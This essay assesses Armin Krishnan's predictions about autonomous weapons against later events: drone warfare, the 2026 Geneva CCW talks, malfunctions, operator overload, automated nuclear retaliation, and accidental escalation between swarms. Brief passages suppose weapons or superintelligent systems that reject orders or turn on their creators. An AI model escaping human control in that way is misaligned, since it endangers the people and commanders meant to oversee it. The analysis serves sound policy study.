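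Armed groups changed their methods within a few years. Islamic State fighters dropped small bombs from commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Hamas, whose drones Krishnan had dismissed in 2010 as nothing groundbreaking, used drones to attack Israeli observation posts on 7 October 2023. Both were large organisations with money and territory, so his point about conservatism may still hold for small terrorist cells. Their drones also mostly relied on remote control or preset routes. Krishnan expected radio jammers to be an effective defence, and they can be against a drone that needs its operator, but they would do much less against one that navigates and finds targets by itself.

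He also expected internal wars to remain small and low-tech, with humans doing most of the fighting. Humans still do most of it, but rebels in Myanmar have bombed army posts with commercial and home-made drones, and both sides in Sudan's civil war have used long-range attack drones. Krishnan seems to have assumed that high technology would stay expensive.

Krishnan's remark that conflicts against major military powers had "fortunately become far less likely" looks weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began such a conflict. One war can't refute a claim about probability, and the major powers have not fought each other directly. But Krishnan had counted on such wars being rare, and he thought states would hold autonomous weapons in reserve for them.

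The war has involved enormous numbers of robots but, so far, much less autonomy. In October 2025 Scharre told Rodriguez that there were certainly tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, mostly under remote control and not working together. Some can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link, but if the pilot has already picked the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. Jamming creates a strong incentive to give drones more autonomy, though both armies also get around it by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables.

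Krishnan's prediction that unmanned systems would be "first and foremost defensive" was wrong about drones as a whole, since drones hunt soldiers and vehicles, but it was closer to the truth about autonomous weapons. The best-established autonomous weapons are still air and missile defences, which Scharre says armies have seldom used in their automated modes, though Sauer noted in 2016 that an American anti-ship missile and the British Brimstone could already choose targets by themselves in the last phase of flight. The word "defensive" is also ambiguous, as the war in Ukraine shows. Ukraine's attack drones defend the country against an invasion, and according to Scharre, drones on both sides have helped keep the front static because neither army can gather troops for an assault without being seen.

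### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. One protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. Sauer warned that this precedent had limits, because autonomous weapons are more useful to armies than blinding lasers and share more technology with civilian products. In 2016, 14 countries wanted a preventive ban. By November 2026, nearly 100 supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to a news report reprinted by the law professor Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had jointly asked governments to finish negotiating one by 2026.

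The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the CCW's 128 member states had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

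The wording mattered because every member of the CCW has a veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 started the week with majority support. The majority then made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the result as a significant step forward, while campaigners called it watered-down. Both descriptions are fair, because states have a mandate to draft something but Russia or the United States can still stop it from becoming law.

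The outcome supports Krishnan's belief that countries with the technology would not let others ban it. But it also casts doubt on his alternatives, since limits on the major powers' robots would need the consent of the same governments. The new mandate neither requires nor rules out numerical caps, inspections or export controls. Thöni expects the talks to work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate. This resembles Krishnan's 2009 idea of banning some types and making special rules for others, although he would have drawn the line between offensive and defensive weapons.

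Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks within the convention had disappointed them or failed. Løvold thinks they will now have to do so again. A treaty without Russia and the United States might strengthen the taboo that Sauer hoped for, but neither country could use it to check what software the other had installed.

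## Loss of control and accidental escalation

Krishnan told Dabringer that soldiers place autonomous weapons on the battlefield and they then do what they are supposed to do, "if we are lucky". A weapon may malfunction or attack the wrong target. A weapon that learns may start to behave in ways its makers cannot predict. An operator may have so many machines to watch that supervision becomes a formality. Opposing machines may react to each other faster than any leader can intervene.

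Krishnan discussed malfunctions and limited supervision in the 2010 interview, and self-learning weapons in his 2013 essay for E-IR. Other researchers did most to explain how opposing machines might start a war by accident. Such a war is the most serious danger because it could involve nuclear powers.

### Malfunctions and mistaken targets

Krishnan proposed limiting the firepower that an autonomous weapon controls, so that it does less damage when it malfunctions or picks the wrong target. Ideally, it would only disarm people or temporarily disable them. But he also told Dabringer that highly autonomous weapons would probably be useful only in high-intensity wars, where they would need a lot of firepower to destroy military targets. The autonomous weapons that armies most want would therefore also do the most damage if they malfunctioned or picked the wrong target.

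Krishnan also wanted safety standards that would require manufacturers to state a weapon's exact limits. If something went wrong, investigators could check whether the commander had followed the rules and whether the weapon had worked as the manufacturer guaranteed. He thought a government would be grossly negligent if it deployed a weapon that was not reliable and predictable enough. Such rules would help assign blame but do less to prevent accidents, because a weapon is most likely to fail in conditions that nobody thought to test.

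Highly automated defences have already killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Unlike a single soldier who misidentifies an aircraft, batteries that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, note that the risk of machines rapidly destroying their own side's forces gives armies a reason to keep humans involved. That incentive is weaker when the likely victims are another country's civilians.

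### Weapons that learn

Krishnan's most alarming scenarios involve machines that nobody can control. The last chapter of *Killer Robots* describes wars fought with nanorobots and swarms of killing machines that could turn on their creators. In 2010 he told Dabringer that governments should try to stop anyone from putting a superintelligent computer in charge of weapons or anything else society depends on. He called this danger very hypothetical, but thought it was probably not too soon to regulate, or at least have a public debate.

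Three years later, in the E-IR essay, he doubted with good reason that any military would want such machines, because they would be "inherently unpredictable" and perhaps smart enough to question or reject orders. He expected the most advanced armed forces instead to attack with weapons programmed to hit particular targets, or to send soldiers into battle alongside robots of limited autonomy.

Commanders want weapons they can plan around, and an assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center supports Krishnan on this point. According to the assessment, the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because senior policymakers will worry about escalation and about AI models whose workings they cannot inspect.

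But Krishnan's argument depends on an army being able to tell beforehand which weapons are unpredictable. A weapon may pass every test and then fail in a war, when an enemy is trying to confuse it. Armies also have a reason to want weapons that adapt, since, as Krishnan pointed out, an enemy who works out a robot's fixed rules can defeat it. An army could therefore end up with an unpredictable weapon without wanting one. A swarm could also attack its own side without rebelling, if its target recognition was faulty or someone hacked it.

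Krishnan also expected machine intelligence to remain tied to particular contexts, even if it reached a human level by 2029, as some technologists were predicting. This limit looks less likely to hold now that a single AI model can write software, do advanced mathematics and hold a conversation. His concern about superintelligent computers is therefore less hypothetical than it was in 2010, although a capable general model poses this danger only once somebody connects it to weapons.

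### One operator and twenty machines

The thin supervision that Krishnan foresaw would leave operators little time for each decision. Suppose one operator supervises 20 machines, and each needs a decision every two minutes. The operator has six seconds per decision, with no breaks. If one difficult case takes 30 seconds, five more requests will arrive in the meantime.

Software could handle nine out of ten requests and pass the rest to the operator, who would have a full minute for each. But the software would be deciding which cases were difficult, and the operator would never see its mistakes in the cases it classed as routine.

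What a machine does when its operator doesn't respond also matters. When the operator is overloaded, a machine that holds its fire will miss some targets, while one that fires unless the operator objects may kill innocent people. An army that is losing machines to a faster enemy will be tempted to let them fire without waiting for an answer.

Krishnan asked how anyone could establish after an attack that a human had really been in the loop. Altmann and Sauer suggest that a treaty could require every relevant weapon to carry a digital "glass box" that records the data passing between the weapon and its operator. A country suspected of cheating would hand over the encrypted records to an international monitoring organisation. The timestamps could show that an operator had approved ten attacks in a minute, but not how carefully the operator had considered each one. The organisation would also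 receive the records too late to stop a war that the attacks had started.

### Doomsday systems and nuclear bombers

Krishnan also wanted to prevent "doomsday systems" that would automatically retaliate against any attack. Such a system would respond to a convincing false alarm just as it would to a real attack. A country might still want one because an enemy could not hope to escape retaliation by killing its leaders or cutting their communications. It might even make the leaders calmer, because they would not have to launch their missiles on an uncertain warning for fear of losing the chance. States that doubt whether their nuclear forces would survive a first strike have the most reason to want such a system.

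Krishnan called these systems very hypothetical too, but the Soviet Union had built something close to one by the mid-1980s. Its Perimeter system could send launch orders to the surviving missiles if a nuclear attack cut off the leadership, although a few officers in a bunker still had to approve.

Krishnan reported a related argument for keeping crews aboard nuclear bombers, which is that people are very reluctant to pull the trigger and will do it only in extreme circumstances, while a robot just follows an algorithm without understanding the moral consequences. The Cold War offers some support for this. Altmann and Sauer recall that both superpowers received several false indications of nuclear attack, from causes such as sunlight reflected off clouds and training tapes accidentally fed into the warning system. Each time, people checked again and held back. They had time to do so because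 bombers and cruise missiles needed hours to reach their targets and ballistic missiles needed 10 to 30 minutes.

The people involved in the false alarms were on the ground, so the incidents are better evidence for keeping humans in decisions generally than for keeping crews in bombers. Ballistic missiles have never carried crews, and an uncrewed bomber could also wait for a human order before releasing its weapon. A crew adds another chance for somebody to refuse, which would matter most if the order were a mistake.

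In 2022 the United States declared that it would always keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain adopted a similar policy that year, but Russia and China had not done so when Foreign Affairs (2024) compared their positions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of these decisions.

Such promises do not cover the advice the human receives. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, worries that the major powers will rely on machines to interpret sensor data, work out an enemy's intentions and choose a response. The machines assess political context poorly, and hackers can deceive them. A president who has a few minutes to decide whether to follow a computer's recommendation to launch is in much the same position as the operator with 20 machines.

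### When machines react to each other

Altmann and Sauer list the last chapter of *Killer Robots* among the few earlier works on how autonomous weapons might affect peace and stability. They begin their own argument by noting that a remote-control link can delay a weapon's response by up to a few seconds, and that a human may need minutes to think. An army that expects to lose its machines during the delay will let software respond.

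Suppose two countries have deployed swarms close to each other during a severe political crisis. Each swarm's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, by evading or perhaps by shooting back before the enemy can destroy it. One side's software misidentifies a glint of sunlight as the flame of a rocket and fires. The other side's software detects a real attack and fires back. If each needs half a second to respond, they can make 20 moves between them in ten seconds, before anyone has time to make a phone call.

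Neither country could have tested this beforehand, because each has only its own software. Civilian programs already interact in ways their owners did not intend. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. The stock exchange had automatic circuit breakers that suspended trading, but Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above governments could halt two armies in the same way.

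The most doubtful step in this scenario is the decision to let machines shoot back before a war has begun. An army could program its swarm only to evade until a human gave permission to fire. It would lose more machines if the attack was real, but Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to be made of cheap, disposable drones, so some losses should be tolerable. The pressure to shoot first would be much stronger if the swarm was protecting an aircraft carrier with thousands of people on board.

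They also see a risk of deliberate attack. Swarms put no soldiers in danger, may cost little, and can overwhelm defences by coming from many directions at once, so a government may gain a lot by striking first. This could unsettle nuclear powers in particular. Small drones might damage the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on, and underwater drones might help to track missile submarines. Even an attacker with little confidence of destroying the other side's nuclear weapons this way could make that side very nervous. Klare adds that some radars and command centres serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If a swarm attacked one to win a conventional battle, the other side might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike.

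Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading powers to keep swarms apart and to exclude nuclear weapons from autonomous attack. They doubted that any capable state would accept the loss of military power. Klare prioritizes a narrower agreement against swarm attacks on missile submarines, mobile missiles and other forces meant for retaliation. That should be easier to negotiate, since a country gains little by convincing a nuclear rival that it must launch immediately or lose the ability to do so.

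### When the casualty is a drone

Even if machines start shooting by accident, leaders still decide how to respond, and they may find the loss of a machine easier to forgive than the loss of a person. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a remotely piloted surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. The next day he wrote that he had called off strikes on three sites because 150 people might have died, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

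Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether this kind of restraint is typical. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three read that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died.

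None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that all three teams favouring strikes would be in the crewed group would have been 1 in 35. The teams that lost drones still wanted to discourage further attacks, for example with diplomatic protests or a show of force, but one officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator". Two of the teams that lost a crew planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

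Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. So deaths may not be the only reason officers treat the two differently.

This is good evidence that losing a drone is less provocative than losing a crew, but not that drones make crises safer overall. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that a government that expects no retaliation may shoot down more drones, and he thinks repeated losses could eventually bring a stronger response. The rules for such incidents are also unsettled. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, calling it a hazard to navigation, and the United States said the seizure was unlawful. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*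 uses this case to show how countries can escalate inadvertently when they disagree about what they may do to each other's uncrewed vehicles.

Restraint also depends on whether anyone has died. The Global Hawk was unarmed, and nobody was hurt when it crashed. An autonomous weapon that mistakenly returned fire could kill the crew of an Iranian missile battery, and Iran would then be responding to the deaths of its soldiers. Trump also had hours to change his mind, which a leader may not have if autonomous weapons on both sides keep firing.

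### What wargames can test

RAND, an American research organisation, looked more directly at machine speed in a wargame for its exploratory report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In a simulated conventional conflict, players chose how much autonomy to give their AI and autonomous systems, and used those settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. Giving a machine more autonomy may make a threat convincing because the player gives up some control, but that loss of control also makes an accident more likely.

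RAND also concluded that crewed systems may be better than uncrewed ones at deterring an attack. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, since an enemy has less to fear from attacking a machine if the attack won't start a war. RAND added that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

The game makes accidental escalation more plausible, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely it is. Designers have to make assumptions about how future machines will behave, and different assumptions might produce a different result. Lin-Greenberg's games avoided this problem by leaving out the machines' behaviour. They also had no opposing team, so they could measure the first response to a shootdown but not whether the other side would have retaliated. Lin-Greenberg warns that players may also take more risks than they would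 in a real crisis, because nobody dies if they are wrong.

Running many war games would help, but experienced officers have little time to play them, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In a fictional crisis between the United States and China involving an AI-enabled weapon, the models' answers overlapped considerably with those of human players. Using models could make it easier to test many versions of a scenario, but models that imitate players will also reproduce any way the game misrepresents a real crisis.

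More recent exercises have concentrated on senior officials. RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times, with participants playing the officials who advise an American president on national security. They had to work out what a crisis involving advanced AI meant, discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response. This is a sensible way to test whether a government is prepared for such a crisis, but it assumes that the officials have time to meet, and the shooting in the clash that Altmann and Sauer describe could be over before they do.
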